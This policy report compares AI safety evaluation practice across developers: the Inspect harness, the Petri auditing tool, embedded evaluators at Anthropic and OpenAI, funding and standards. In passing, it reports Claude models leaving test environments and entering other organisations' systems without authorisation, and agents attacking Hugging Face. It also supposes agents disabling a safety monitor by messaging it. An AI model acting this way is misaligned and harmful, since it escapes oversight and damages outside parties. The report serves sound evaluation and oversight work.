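Long tasks can exceed the amount of text a model can take in at once. When a conversation approaches this limit, Inspect can compress the earlier part. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Compaction* guide, Inspect's automatic mode uses OpenAI's or Anthropic's own compression service if the model supports one, and otherwise has a model write a summary. OpenAI describes its compressed version as opaque and not intended for people to interpret, so an evaluator can't check whether it left out important information. Using written summaries for every model would make the method uniform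 and readable, but it could put a model at a disadvantage if it works better with its developer's own service.

Evaluators face a similar choice with tools. By default, Inspect's web search uses each developer's own search service, so a difference in scores could come from the search engine. Evaluators can avoid this by choosing one external service for all models. Inspect's text editor is harder to make neutral. Its format comes from Anthropic's editor, and Claude automatically gets Anthropic's native version, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Standard Tools* guide. Other models can use the editor too, but Claude may benefit from being more familiar with it.

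Safety filters can distort a comparison more seriously. Inspect turns off Google's adjustable content filters by default, but it cannot turn off the classifiers that screen requests to Anthropic's Claude 5 models. A test of harmful requests could therefore compare Gemini without these filters to Claude with its classifiers on. The classifiers may also interrupt a harmless task. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that they check files and search results as well as the user's messages, so a file in the test environment might trigger them.

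Anthropic's API returns a blocked request as a successful response with a special label. Inspect detects the label, but a harness that doesn't could score the response as a wrong answer. If the evaluator has allowed another Claude model to answer blocked requests, Inspect also records which model answered, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Fallbacks* guide. Meta's API signals a blocked prompt in three different ways, which Inspect converts into one. When a model writes its own refusal, there is no signal, so the scorer has to recognise the refusal from the text.

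A developer can also change the model behind a name. In September 2026 DeepSeek retired V4 Flash and began answering requests for it with V4.1 Flash. An evaluator who reran an old test under the old name would get no error but would be testing the newer model. The adapter can't prevent this, though the date in the log would help someone work out what had happened.

Inspect changes quickly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* (2026) lists 11 releases between 6 and 31 October. Before the 9 October release, Inspect counted some of the reasoning of OpenAI's reasoning models twice, and so compressed their conversations too early. The release fixed this fault. It also changed the order of text and images in some prompts, with a warning that baseline scores might shift. Evaluators should therefore test all the models with the same version, and may need to rerun old tests after an update.

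### A common record for results

Harnesses also save their results in different formats. Every Eval Ever defines a common format, with fields for who ran the test, which model they tested, how they accessed it, what settings they used, and what the score means. A separate file can hold the individual prompts, answers and tool calls. The project's converters translate logs from Inspect, HELM and EleutherAI's harness, and it also accepts results from papers and leaderboards.

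These two invented records, in simplified form, show the information needed to compare two runs:

| Field | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | The developer | An outside evaluator |
| Model | Model X | Model X |
| Date | 3 October 2026 | 20 November 2026 |
| Access | Developer's API | Cloud company's API |
| Harness | Inspect 0.3.276 | Inspect 0.3.287 |
| Agent and tools | Developer's coding product | Simple agent with a shell |
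| Reasoning effort | Max | Not recorded |
| Limit per task | 300 messages | 30 messages |
| Test | The same 100 challenges | The same 100 challenges |
| Metric | Share solved, one attempt | Share solved, one attempt |
| Score | 62% | 48% |
| Standard error | 4.9 points | 5.0 points |

If we treat the runs as independent, the standard error of the difference is √(4.9² + 5.0²), or about 7 points. The gap of 14 points is twice that, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The agent, the message limit, the reasoning effort or an unannounced change to the model could each have caused it. An evaluator can't determine which from the records, but can use them to decide what to change in a third run. The evaluator could also check the files of individual answers to see whether the second run failed on different challenges or ran out of messages on the longest ones.

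How a metric is defined matters as much as the settings. Perplexity, for example, measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. Batzner and colleagues give two values for the open model Llama 2 7B on the same text, 5.47 and 8.79. Both come from the same total prediction error, *L*. One program calculated the first value as e^(*L*/number of tokens), and another calculated the second as e^(*L*/number of words). The ratio of their natural logarithms, 2.17 to 1.70, shows that the text had about 1.28 tokens per word. The model performed identically in both cases, but a table that labeled both values "perplexity" would make one look much worse.

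Batzner and colleagues also used the format to check HELM's published results. They reran three models on 14 benchmarks and compared the answers one by one, which exposed two problems that an average score would have hidden. On one benchmark, the old and new runs had used different examples because the data-processing software had changed the order of the rows. On another, HELM's official records for the open model Pythia contained only empty answers, which had scored zero, while the new run produced text and a few correct answers. The researchers could not always identify the cause of a discrepancy from the records, because some details of the original set-up were missing.

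By May 2026 the project had collected more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Most of the records are incomplete: averaged across the 31 source formats, only 23% of results included the temperature and 27% the platform that ran the model. The project accepts incomplete records because requiring complete ones would exclude most existing results. Its automatic validation checks whether a record has the required fields in the right form, not whether the score is correct. *Evaluation Cards* uses the same records to warn readers about missing settings.

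The format is also less suitable for tests in which several models work together. In EvalEval's *Review summary* of an earlier version, a reviewer asked how to record a system that passes requests between models and was told that support would come later. For example, when Claude Opus 4.8 answers some of the questions meant for Fable 5.1, Inspect's log records which model gave each answer, but a summary that names only Fable would omit this.

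### Checking the test before using it

Common software can run a bad test on every model as easily as a good one, so the UK institute set rules for outsiders who submit tests of how well AI agents work on their own. *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* (Black, Arbeid and colleagues) requires every test to use Inspect, follow a common code template and score answers automatically.

 

Black and colleagues also require evidence that the test works. The test's author must supply an Inspect log in which a leading model or a person completes at least one sample, or one from each category if the test has several. They must then run the test on a leading model and read the logs for API errors, broken tools and other faults that could lower its score. The second check is more useful for comparing developers, but a run on one model can miss a fault that affects only another developer's API, so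 an evaluator comparing several developers should read logs from each of their models.

The rules also require custom tools and scorers to have their own automated checks. Each test must include a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that helps people detect whether the test has entered a model's training data. The string keeps the test out of training data only if developers search for it and remove the files that contain it.

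The standard also recommends that authors consult an expert in the field. They should fix the versions of all software and replace live websites with static copies, so that the test doesn't change over time. They should use a model as a grader only to compare an answer with a known correct one, because models are less reliable when they assign numerical ratings. After a review, the institute adds accepted tests to a private collection, although the software and the rules are public.

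### Petri and the problem of a developer's grader

Developers can also release tools they built for their own use. Anthropic published Petri in October 2025 with 111 seed prompts and results for 14 models, according to its *Petri* announcement. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* reports that Anthropic had already used the tool in its exercise with OpenAI. In Petri, as in that exercise, one model acts as the auditor and talks to the target, and another acts as the judge.

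In May 2026 Anthropic handed development of Petri to Meridian Labs so that people would regard Petri's results as neutral. Meridian now works on it with the UK institute's red team, which looks for weaknesses in AI systems. The current version has more than 170 seed prompts and 38 scoring criteria. An add-on called Dish can run a test with a product's real system prompt and scaffold, which makes it harder for the target to recognise the test.

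Anthropic's researchers did the original work on the tool, so its design still reflects their influence despite the change of maintainer. Their choices about what counts as concerning behaviour may favour models trained with similar aims. The examples in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* guide use Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor and Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, with an OpenAI model as the target. A Claude judge might give higher scores to answers that resemble its own. The size of this bias, if it exists, is uncertain, but OpenAI's grader in 2025 penalised Claude's tactful refusals, which shows that unfamiliar wording can affect a score.

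Petri lets users choose any model as the judge, so they can measure whether a judge favours its own developer's models. Suppose a Claude judge gives Claude an average of 2 for concerning behaviour and an OpenAI model 3, where higher is worse. If an OpenAI judge reads the same conversations and reverses those scores, the ranking depends on the judge. If both judges agree, this bias is a less likely explanation, but they could still share a mistake, so people should also score a sample of the conversations. Neither check would correct for an auditor that is better at provoking one developer's models than another's. To check for that, the evaluator would have to repeat the conversations with a different auditor.

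Unless the evaluator chooses a grader, Inspect's standard model-graded scorers use the model under test to grade its own answers. Anthropic's ExploitGym runs had the same problem. Using the same grader for every model makes the grading consistent, but that grader still comes from some developer.

### Publishing the tools without the live questions

Because Inspect and Petri are openly released, a small evaluator can use them without building its own software, and outsiders can find faults in the code. Sharing results also saves money. Batzner and colleagues conservatively estimate that repeating the runs in their collection would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

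The main drawback of publishing a test is contamination, because the questions can end up in training data. Petri is less vulnerable to memorisation than a fixed list of questions because its auditor writes a new conversation each time. But a developer can still train a model to behave well in the kinds of scenario that Petri's public seed prompts describe, even without intending to cheat. For example, if Anthropic uses Petri to find and correct faults during development, a good Petri score for Claude becomes weaker evidence of how Claude behaves in situations the tool doesn't cover.

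The Canadian AI Safety Institute favours maximum transparency, except for sensitive material such as datasets on biological or cyber threats and details of successful jailbreaks, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Evaluators would still publish their aims and methods. They could take a similar approach to harmless tests that publication would spoil, making the harness, adapters and scoring code public but keeping the live questions private. In Every Eval Ever, they could publish the score and settings immediately and release the file of individual answers when they retire the test.

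Outsiders could not then check the live questions for mistakes, so someone independent of the test's author would need to review them, as the UK institute does for its private collection. An ordinary API also sends every live question through the developer's servers, so an evaluator who doesn't trust the developer to discard them would have to use an enclave or replace the questions after each round.

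## Who could act as a neutral tester, and on what terms?

If the live questions have to stay private, an organisation other than the developers must hold them, run them and check the grading. To compare developers, it also needs access to several companies' models. A neutral tester is an evaluator that can do all this and has nothing to gain from one model scoring better than another.

Many outside assessments have a purpose other than comparing developers. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) distinguishes confirmatory assessments, in which an outsider examines how a developer ran its tests and whether they support its conclusions, from robustness assessments, in which the outsider applies independent methods. Confirmatory assessments could show that OpenAI and Anthropic had each run their own tests properly, but the two companies' results would still come from different tests, so a neutral tester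 has to use its own.

### Five kinds of tester

No existing organisation is strong on every count. This is a rough comparison of the candidates:

| Candidate | Independence from developers | Expertise | Security clearance | Funding | Access to several developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | High, but open to political pressure | Strong on cyber and biological risks | Yes | Taxes | Yes, where developers agree |
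| Non-profit evaluator | Fairly high, but needs developers' goodwill | Strong in its speciality | Uncommon | Donations, free use of models | Yes |
| Commercial laboratory | Low if developers are major customers | Varies | Some firms | Fees | Yes, unless a contract forbids it |
| Industry-funded body | Low unless outsiders run it | Strong | Uncommon | Developers' contributions | Yes, for its members |
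| Accredited auditors with a public overseer | Potentially high | Still to be built up | Possible | Fees or a levy | Yes, if the law requires it |

Government institutes have already compared developers on a small scale. In November 2024 the US and UK institutes published their first joint evaluation, of an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tested it alongside its predecessor and two OpenAI models, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. The new Sonnet completed 90% of the non-expert hacking tasks, more than its predecessor or GPT-4o. Governments can also give staff clearance to see classified material, so they can base tests on real weapons research or intelligence about attackers.

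The main doubt about institutes is political, because a government may want its own country's companies to do well and a new administration can change an institute's mission. A joint test by several countries would be harder for any one of them to slant. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) could organise one, since its ten members include the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, though not China. Institutes also depend on developers for access to models. Anthropic kept one of its models out of the UK's pre-release tests, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

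Non-profit evaluators have the most experience inside the companies. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR read a draft internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its report. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions.

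METR takes no money from the large developers but accepts free access to their models, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still doubt its independence because it came out of the AI safety movement, to which Anthropic also has ties. A shared outlook could affect which risks an evaluator thinks worth testing. But METR has published criticism of Anthropic's risk reports, so it is more plausible that METR overlooks some risks than that it deliberately favours Anthropic.

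Commercial laboratories can hire quickly and take on large jobs, but their customers are often the companies they test. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the developer. Anthropic also wants them to be financially independent, yet Clubic reports that it pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for the first phase of its evaluation work. One contract is unlikely to make a firm of Accenture's size dependent on Anthropic. Their wider partnership is a bigger concern, because each company plans to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years.

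Anthropic is also in early talks with Hugging Face, which Nvidia has bought. Nvidia sells chips to leading developers, so it has a commercial interest in their success. Hugging Face would have a separate conflict of interest if it tested OpenAI, whose agents attacked it in July.

An industry-funded body could save money by maintaining one set of tests for all its members. Google's enclave pilot relied on unused questions from the MLCommons consortium, which has shown that an industry group can write a test and keep it from a developer. However, the companies that fund such a body may also control its rules. They could choose easy tests or quietly drop one that they all did badly on. Such a body seems better suited to maintaining common software than to deciding whether a member's model is safe.

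Accredited private auditors could combine the capacity of commercial firms with public supervision, but somebody must first decide who qualifies. The European Commission's AI Office has held a workshop on this question and published a report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

A government institute looks like the best choice to run common tests involving classified or dangerous material. Non-profits are better placed to examine a company's training and monitoring, since some already work in developers' offices. One organisation doesn't need to do both, provided the evaluators agree on a shared set of tests.

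### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

Evaluators have tried to set their own terms. In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group chaired by Conrad Stosz of Transluce, published a standard, AEF-1, titled *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. An evaluator fills in the standard's checklist for a particular evaluation and publishes the answers, so readers can see the conditions it worked under.

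Two of AEF-1's conditions concern independence. The developer must not have had organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must have clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest. For example, the evaluator states on the checklist whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. METR, SecureBio and Transluce were early adopters of AEF-1. It makes an evaluation easier to judge, but evaluators complete the checklist themselves, so it gives less assurance than an inspection by someone else.

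The Forum went further in September 2026, after several chief executives had called for embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access close to that of its staff. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. It sets five conditions:

1. **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. Developers do not own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and do not make payment depend on the findings.
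2. **Several points of view.** Each developer takes in more than one evaluator, with expertise in different risks, and lets them report where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
3. **Transparency.** Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms. They can speak freely to the company's board. The company may redact a report only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
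4. **Protection from retaliation.** A developer cannot punish an evaluator for an unflattering conclusion by suing it or cutting off its funding.
5. **Access.** Evaluators can use the same systems, data, tools and offices as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and can talk to relevant staff in private. Customers' sensitive data may be excluded.

The first condition allows a developer to pay for an evaluation as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. But it would probably rule out Accenture as an embedded evaluator at Anthropic if their planned investments count as significant business. The third condition is open to dispute because "intellectual property" could cover much of what an evaluator learns about training.

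Many of the letter's signatories work for evaluators, which would gain access and influence if developers accepted its conditions. The conditions therefore deserve close examination, though each addresses a real problem. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided balance of power that evaluators face because there are no uniform rules. The letter alone does not change this, since a company can ignore it without penalty.

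### Would AEF-1 catch a conflict of interest?

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 misses conflicts of interest that ordinary academic journals would catch. In his hypothetical example, a man leaves the AI company his sister runs, gives her his shares, and founds an evaluator with money from their father's charity. The father is also an investor in the company. While the man is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a much better-paid job there. Bak-Coleman says no specific question in the AEF-1 checklist would reveal any of this.

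Bak-Coleman's most convincing objection is that the checklist asks only about jobs held at the time of the evaluation, so it misses a job that ended the month before or an offer to start the month after. The journal PNAS, by contrast, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman cites METR's study of research speed at Anthropic, in which one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, but METR correctly answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. He also cites a co-author of a Transluce report on GPT-4o who had earlier consulted for OpenAI and contributed to that model's system card.

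Bak-Coleman raises a second problem, especially relevant to comparisons. AEF-1 forbids control by the company under evaluation but does not expressly forbid control by its competitor. An evaluator would have to disclose a competitor's shareholding but could still do the work. For example, Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, in April 2025, and Goodfire became an embedded assessor at OpenAI in November 2026. He acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, or even whether it still owns the shares.

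OpenAI also has a connection to Goodfire. The Information, as cited by Mowshowitz, reported that OpenAI considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down. An evaluator with ties to two rivals isn't necessarily neutral between them, since one interest may be much larger than the other.

When Bak-Coleman published an earlier post about the Forum's links to AI companies and wealthy donors, people involved in the project responded by pointing him to AEF-1. The standard partly answers his complaint about jobs, because its general duty to disclose "potential conflicts of interest" could cover a job offer even without a specific question. METR appears to have told its readers about the job discussions, since Bak-Coleman's source for them is the disclosures section of METR's own report. But a busy evaluator is more likely to overlook a general duty than a direct question.

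Adding questions about recent jobs, job offers and competitors' investments would take little effort. Excluding everyone with a connection to a developer would rule out many of the people who can test these models, because they learned to do so at AI companies. Bak-Coleman describes a compromise in American heart specialists' rules for writing medical guidelines. A panel member with ties to a relevant company, including a competitor, can join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations affected. Similarly, a former OpenAI employee could help design a common test but take no part in grading OpenAI's model.

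### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that METR had begun work inside the company. It is developing three tiers of access, which Reuters describes:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Information for a narrowly defined investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | Without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator may question in public |
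| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. Six of its staff have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with these six as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks, according to Clubic.

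Anthropic withholds customer data and legally privileged material. It also withholds model architecture, because it fears that details could leak through evaluators who also work for other developers. It will generally try to share architectural details, after an internal review, if the safety question is important enough. This is a reasonable compromise, though Anthropic decides which questions are important.

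METR can publish its conclusions about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, a much weaker right than it had over METR's study of research speed. METR can also publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. Readers would then know that the two sides disagreed, but not who was right.

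SecureBio is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs permission to publish. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review. New evaluators start with fewer rights so that Anthropic can check whether they have the necessary skills and can keep secrets. But an evaluator hoping to move up a tier has a reason to avoid offending the company during its first review.

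Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside large banks because outsiders know less about the banks' risks than insiders do. The company admits that the comparison is imperfect, since a bank cannot choose its examiners or ask them to leave, whereas Anthropic chose to invite METR.

### OpenAI's principles and contracts

OpenAI published its principles for outside assessors on 22 September 2026. The principles rely on safety cases. Constantin describes a safety case as a structured argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. A safety case consists of specific claims that can be tested against evidence, and it must state its assumptions and the remaining risks.

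OpenAI wants assessors to judge whether the evidence in a safety case is sound, whether company staff followed the conditions, and whether training rewards deception. Others, with grey-box access, would test whether safeguards withstand jailbreaks and prevent models from giving dangerous help with cyberattacks or biology. OpenAI also wants authorised tests of how agents behave under realistic controls. The document gives the company time to fix problems before publication and lets it request redactions.

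This plan works well for checking OpenAI's claims, but less well for comparing them with Anthropic's. If two companies make different safety claims, an assessor can confirm both without learning which model is safer.

Of OpenAI's four November agreements, the two described most fully, with Apollo and Transluce, differ from METR's at Anthropic in several ways:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
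|---|---|---|---|
| Team and period | Six people | Six people for four months | A team approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models with raw reasoning, selected tests and many old transcripts |
| What the company can redact | Narrow categories agreed in advance | Confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
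| What the evaluator can tell the public | That it disputes a redaction | How redactions affect its conclusions | Whether restrictions affected its conclusions, and which requests for access OpenAI refused |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain its conditions and limits as an essential part of the agreement. Another term restricts what Apollo can publish from conversations. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo can publish this only if it verifies the claim independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. Mowshowitz notes that if OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours but also gives the company considerable control over evidence that exists only in employees' memories.

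Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees. She considers these conversations important because employees can point out what evaluators have missed. OpenAI responded that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

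Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment. OpenAI can screen the team for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. If they disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, or go directly to the committee. However, the committee belongs to the organisation under assessment.

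In its first assessment at OpenAI, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. METR will set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will use its own software to help OpenAI monitor and debug training, and will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers. This work is less like an audit than METR's, and Mowshowitz compares it to contract work.

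OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also provides for conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. Cool-off periods could help with the job moves that worry Bak-Coleman if they are long enough and apply to moves in both directions.

METR's terms at Anthropic come closer to the Forum's fifth condition than any of OpenAI's contracts do, but OpenAI's use of four evaluators on separate questions fits the second condition better. Both companies still choose their own evaluators, which experts told Reuters was a concern.

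### Can an evaluator compare two developers from the inside?

METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, but its Anthropic team works in isolation, which may limit METR's ability to compare the two companies directly. According to Clubic, even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the team is doing. METR as a whole can learn about both companies without any individual seeing confidential material from both.

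An evaluator's own software is the easiest to reuse across companies. Transluce can use some of its own tools and evaluations on the OpenAI models it receives, and it could run an identical test at another developer that agreed to the same term. An evaluator would need a developer's permission to use that developer's internal tools at another company. Taking OpenAI's private grader to Anthropic, for example, would reveal how OpenAI judges its models.

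Until findings are public, confidentiality could prevent an evaluator from using what it learned at one company to test another. Suppose METR found that agents at one company could disable a monitor by sending it a certain kind of message. METR would have good reason to try the same attack at a second company, but doing so might reveal the first company's undisclosed weakness. An agreement could allow the evaluator to reuse the general method after removing details of the first company's systems. It could also require the first company to warn others about an urgent security flaw.

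Evaluators need an explicit right to compare companies. The AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators to report disagreements among themselves and with a company's employees, but its five conditions do not mention comparisons between companies. The reported terms at Anthropic and OpenAI don't include that right either. An evaluator could still compare published results, but one company might have redacted a setting that the other disclosed.

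A narrow agreement could solve much of this problem. The evaluator would write a common test, then have a different team run it at each company. Before seeing any results, both companies would agree to release a few items, such as the score, the number of attempts, the time limit and the reasoning effort. A third team, which had seen neither company's secrets, would compare the released items. The companies would reveal little about their models, and neither could withdraw after learning it had done worse. This arrangement would work for a question-and-answer test or a standard agent task. Comparing two companies' training methods would require much more disclosure.

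### Do companies act on outside findings?

Access and independence are worth less if nobody fixes the problems testers find. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, collected 1,120 findings from 449 reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. The researchers classed 211 of the findings as adverse findings about identifiable models or developers that might pose a credible hazard under the companies' own safety frameworks. They judged 179 of those 211 to be significant risks.

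For 154 of the 179 findings (86%), no specific and proportionate response from the company was found on the public record. A measure counted as a response only if it was specific, such as a change to the model or a new safeguard, and the company publicly linked it to the finding.

Companies may have acted on some of the other 86% of the problems. A developer might fix a fault without crediting the evaluator, or replace the model before publishing a response. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154, the true share would be (25 + 77) ÷ 179, or about 57%. The public has no good way to tell whether the true figure is closer to 14% or 100%. An evaluator cannot tell whether to test for a fault again without knowing whether the company fixed it.

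Governments did little better. The researchers documented some policy response to 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action. They recommend formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing faults and verifying repairs, like those in industries such as food, drugs and transport.

Even without a new law, a contract could require a developer to reply to each serious finding by a set date, either describing a repair or explaining why it rejects the finding. The evaluator would then retest any repaired model and publish the result. If the test were common to several developers, the evaluator could also run it on the others' models, which may have the same fault.

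### Who should pay the evaluators, and who should check them?

Fees are the most obvious threat to an evaluator's independence, but *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) lists several others. An evaluator may rely on repeat contracts from one company. Its staff may hold shares they cannot yet sell, or may hope to work for the company later. The paper cites research on financial auditing that found such incentives bias auditors towards conclusions that please management.

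This can happen without fraud. Suppose an evaluator has a 90% chance of renewing a $500,000 contract after a favourable report and a 60% chance after a critical one. A critical report then lowers its expected income by 0.3 × $500,000, or $150,000. If a common fund paid the same fee and assigned the next contract by lot, a critical report would not affect the evaluator's expected income.

Such a fund need not be large. An audit at the second of the four AI Assurance Levels would cost about $1 million, so auditing six developers once a year would cost roughly $6 million, though the price could be higher. Developers could contribute according to their revenue or use of computing power, without choosing which evaluator received the money. Clubic reports that Anthropic thinks the government or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for this work.

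Pooled money would not stop evaluators from depending on developers for access. METR received no fees from developers, but it still let its concern about future invitations affect how it wrote its report on the Hugging Face attack. To remove this pressure, someone other than the developer would have to decide which evaluators get access.

A public body could supervise evaluators as an "auditor of auditors". It could license them, assign them to developers, settle disputes over redactions and repeat some of their tests. If an evaluator had slanted 10 of its 50 reports and the overseer rechecked 10 chosen at random, the overseer would have about a 92% chance of rechecking at least one slanted report. To recognise the slant, it would need access to the original models and records, so developers would have to preserve them.

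Financial auditing provides a precedent. Arthur Andersen earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while also auditing its accounts, and, as Koivula and Tlaie recount, it ignored signs of fraud. After Enron collapsed, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect audit firms. But companies still chose and paid their auditors, so inspection limited the conflict of interest without removing it. An AI overseer that both inspected evaluators and assigned them to developers would go further.

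The German inspection associations known as TÜV began after a brewery boiler exploded in 1865 and more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. An inspector that also insures a boiler has a financial reason to find its faults, because it may have to pay for an accident. An insurer could similarly fund AI evaluations for common, measurable harms such as data theft. This would be much less effective for a catastrophe too large for any insurer to cover, so public money and supervision would still be necessary.

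An overseer would also need a reliable way to tell good evaluations from bad ones. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative outside the settings of a test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, said the problem gets worse as testers move from single models to systems of several agents, because more sources of variation affect the result. If two licensed evaluators reached different conclusions about the same model, the overseer might not know which had made a mistake. The overseer could first give both evaluators the same public model and ask them to explain any difference in their results before they tested a secret one.

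## Which common standards exist, and what does the law require?

Two evaluators who follow the same written standard are less likely to reach conflicting conclusions about a model. A standard can specify how to run a test, how to report it, which results count as unsafe, and who may do the testing. A standard for ExploitBench, for example, could require five attempts at each flaw, make testers publish every setting, set a score above which a model needs stronger safeguards, and exclude testers who own shares in the developer. So far, governments and standards bodies have focused on how to run and report tests, and have mostly left developers to decide which results are unsafe.

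### How to run a test

*Best Practice*, published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in July 2026, gives outside evaluators shared advice on automated tests, in which software or a model grades the answers. It is for evaluators who use existing tests, not those who write their own.

The Network says that "evaluation of outputs should always be comparable", which means using the same scoring criteria, rubrics and graders for every model. Prompts and settings may vary if the evaluator wants to know the most each model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may make another perform below its ability.

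Anthropic's ExploitGym runs would break the rule on grading because each model judged its own attacks, but the rule covers only comparisons by a single evaluator. On ExploitBench, OpenAI pooled five attempts and Anthropic three. The Network asks only that evaluators choose a method that suits their purpose and document it, so both companies could comply and still publish scores that aren't comparable.

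Evaluators should also avoid using the questions for the final score to adjust their prompts. The Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes, and suggests splitting a test into three separate parts. With 100 tasks, an evaluator might use 5 to explore how the model behaves, 70 to improve the prompts and settings, and 25 for the final score.

This keeps scores from being inflated but makes them less precise. For a model that solves half of *n* tasks, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/*n*), which is 5 points with 100 tasks and 10 points with 25. If an evaluator compares two such models on 25 tasks each and treats the runs as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 14 points, so only a gap of at least about 28 points would be convincing. The problem is worse for small tests like ExploitBench, whose 41 flaws would leave only about 10 for the final score.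 The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and an evaluator could keep more tasks for the final score by adjusting the prompts on a similar test.

The advice on records is more demanding. Evaluators should keep full logs of the model's work and the grader's judgements, and record the model version, the company that served the model, the exact version of the test code and all the settings. They should also check a model grader's decisions against human judgements on a representative sample. This could catch errors like those OpenAI found in its jailbreak grader in 2025.

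A company may serve a model in a degraded form, for instance with less precise weights, so the Network suggests that evaluators check early results against the developer's own scores or other published ones and investigate large differences. This will catch some faults, but it could also make evaluators less independent, because they might stop looking for errors once their results agree with the developer's.

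The guidance is also narrow, excluding tests of safeguards, propensities and agents, though the Network notes that much of its advice applies to agents too. It therefore does not cover the jailbreaks and blackmail scenarios that OpenAI and Anthropic used on each other's models. The UK AI Security Institute expects the Network to focus particularly on agents in its next round of guidance. Agent tests can harm people outside the test. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

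### NIST's guidance and the route to an international standard

The Network built on AI 800-2, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing a test, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. Staff at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation wrote the draft, which NIST published in January 2026 and opened to comments until the end of March. The Network was still citing this first version in July.

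In its comments, Princeton University argued that NIST should treat reliability as an objective separate from accuracy. Suppose models X and Y each solve 80% of 100 tasks on average. X solves the same 80 every time, while Y has an 80% chance of solving each task on any attempt. A customer can learn which tasks to give X but can never be sure that Y will solve a given task. An attacker who can keep trying might prefer Y, because it will eventually solve all 100.

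AI 800-2 offers voluntary guidance. NIST is also preparing a formal standard on AI testing, and its *Outline* (2025) defines the main terms. Testing means measuring specified characteristics by a repeatable procedure, while evaluation is the broader judgement of whether something meets documented criteria. By these definitions, running ExploitBench is testing, and deciding whether Mythos 5.1 belongs in Anthropic's lower tier of cyber risk is evaluation. Verification means checking that a product matches its specification, and validation means checking that it meets the needs of its intended use.

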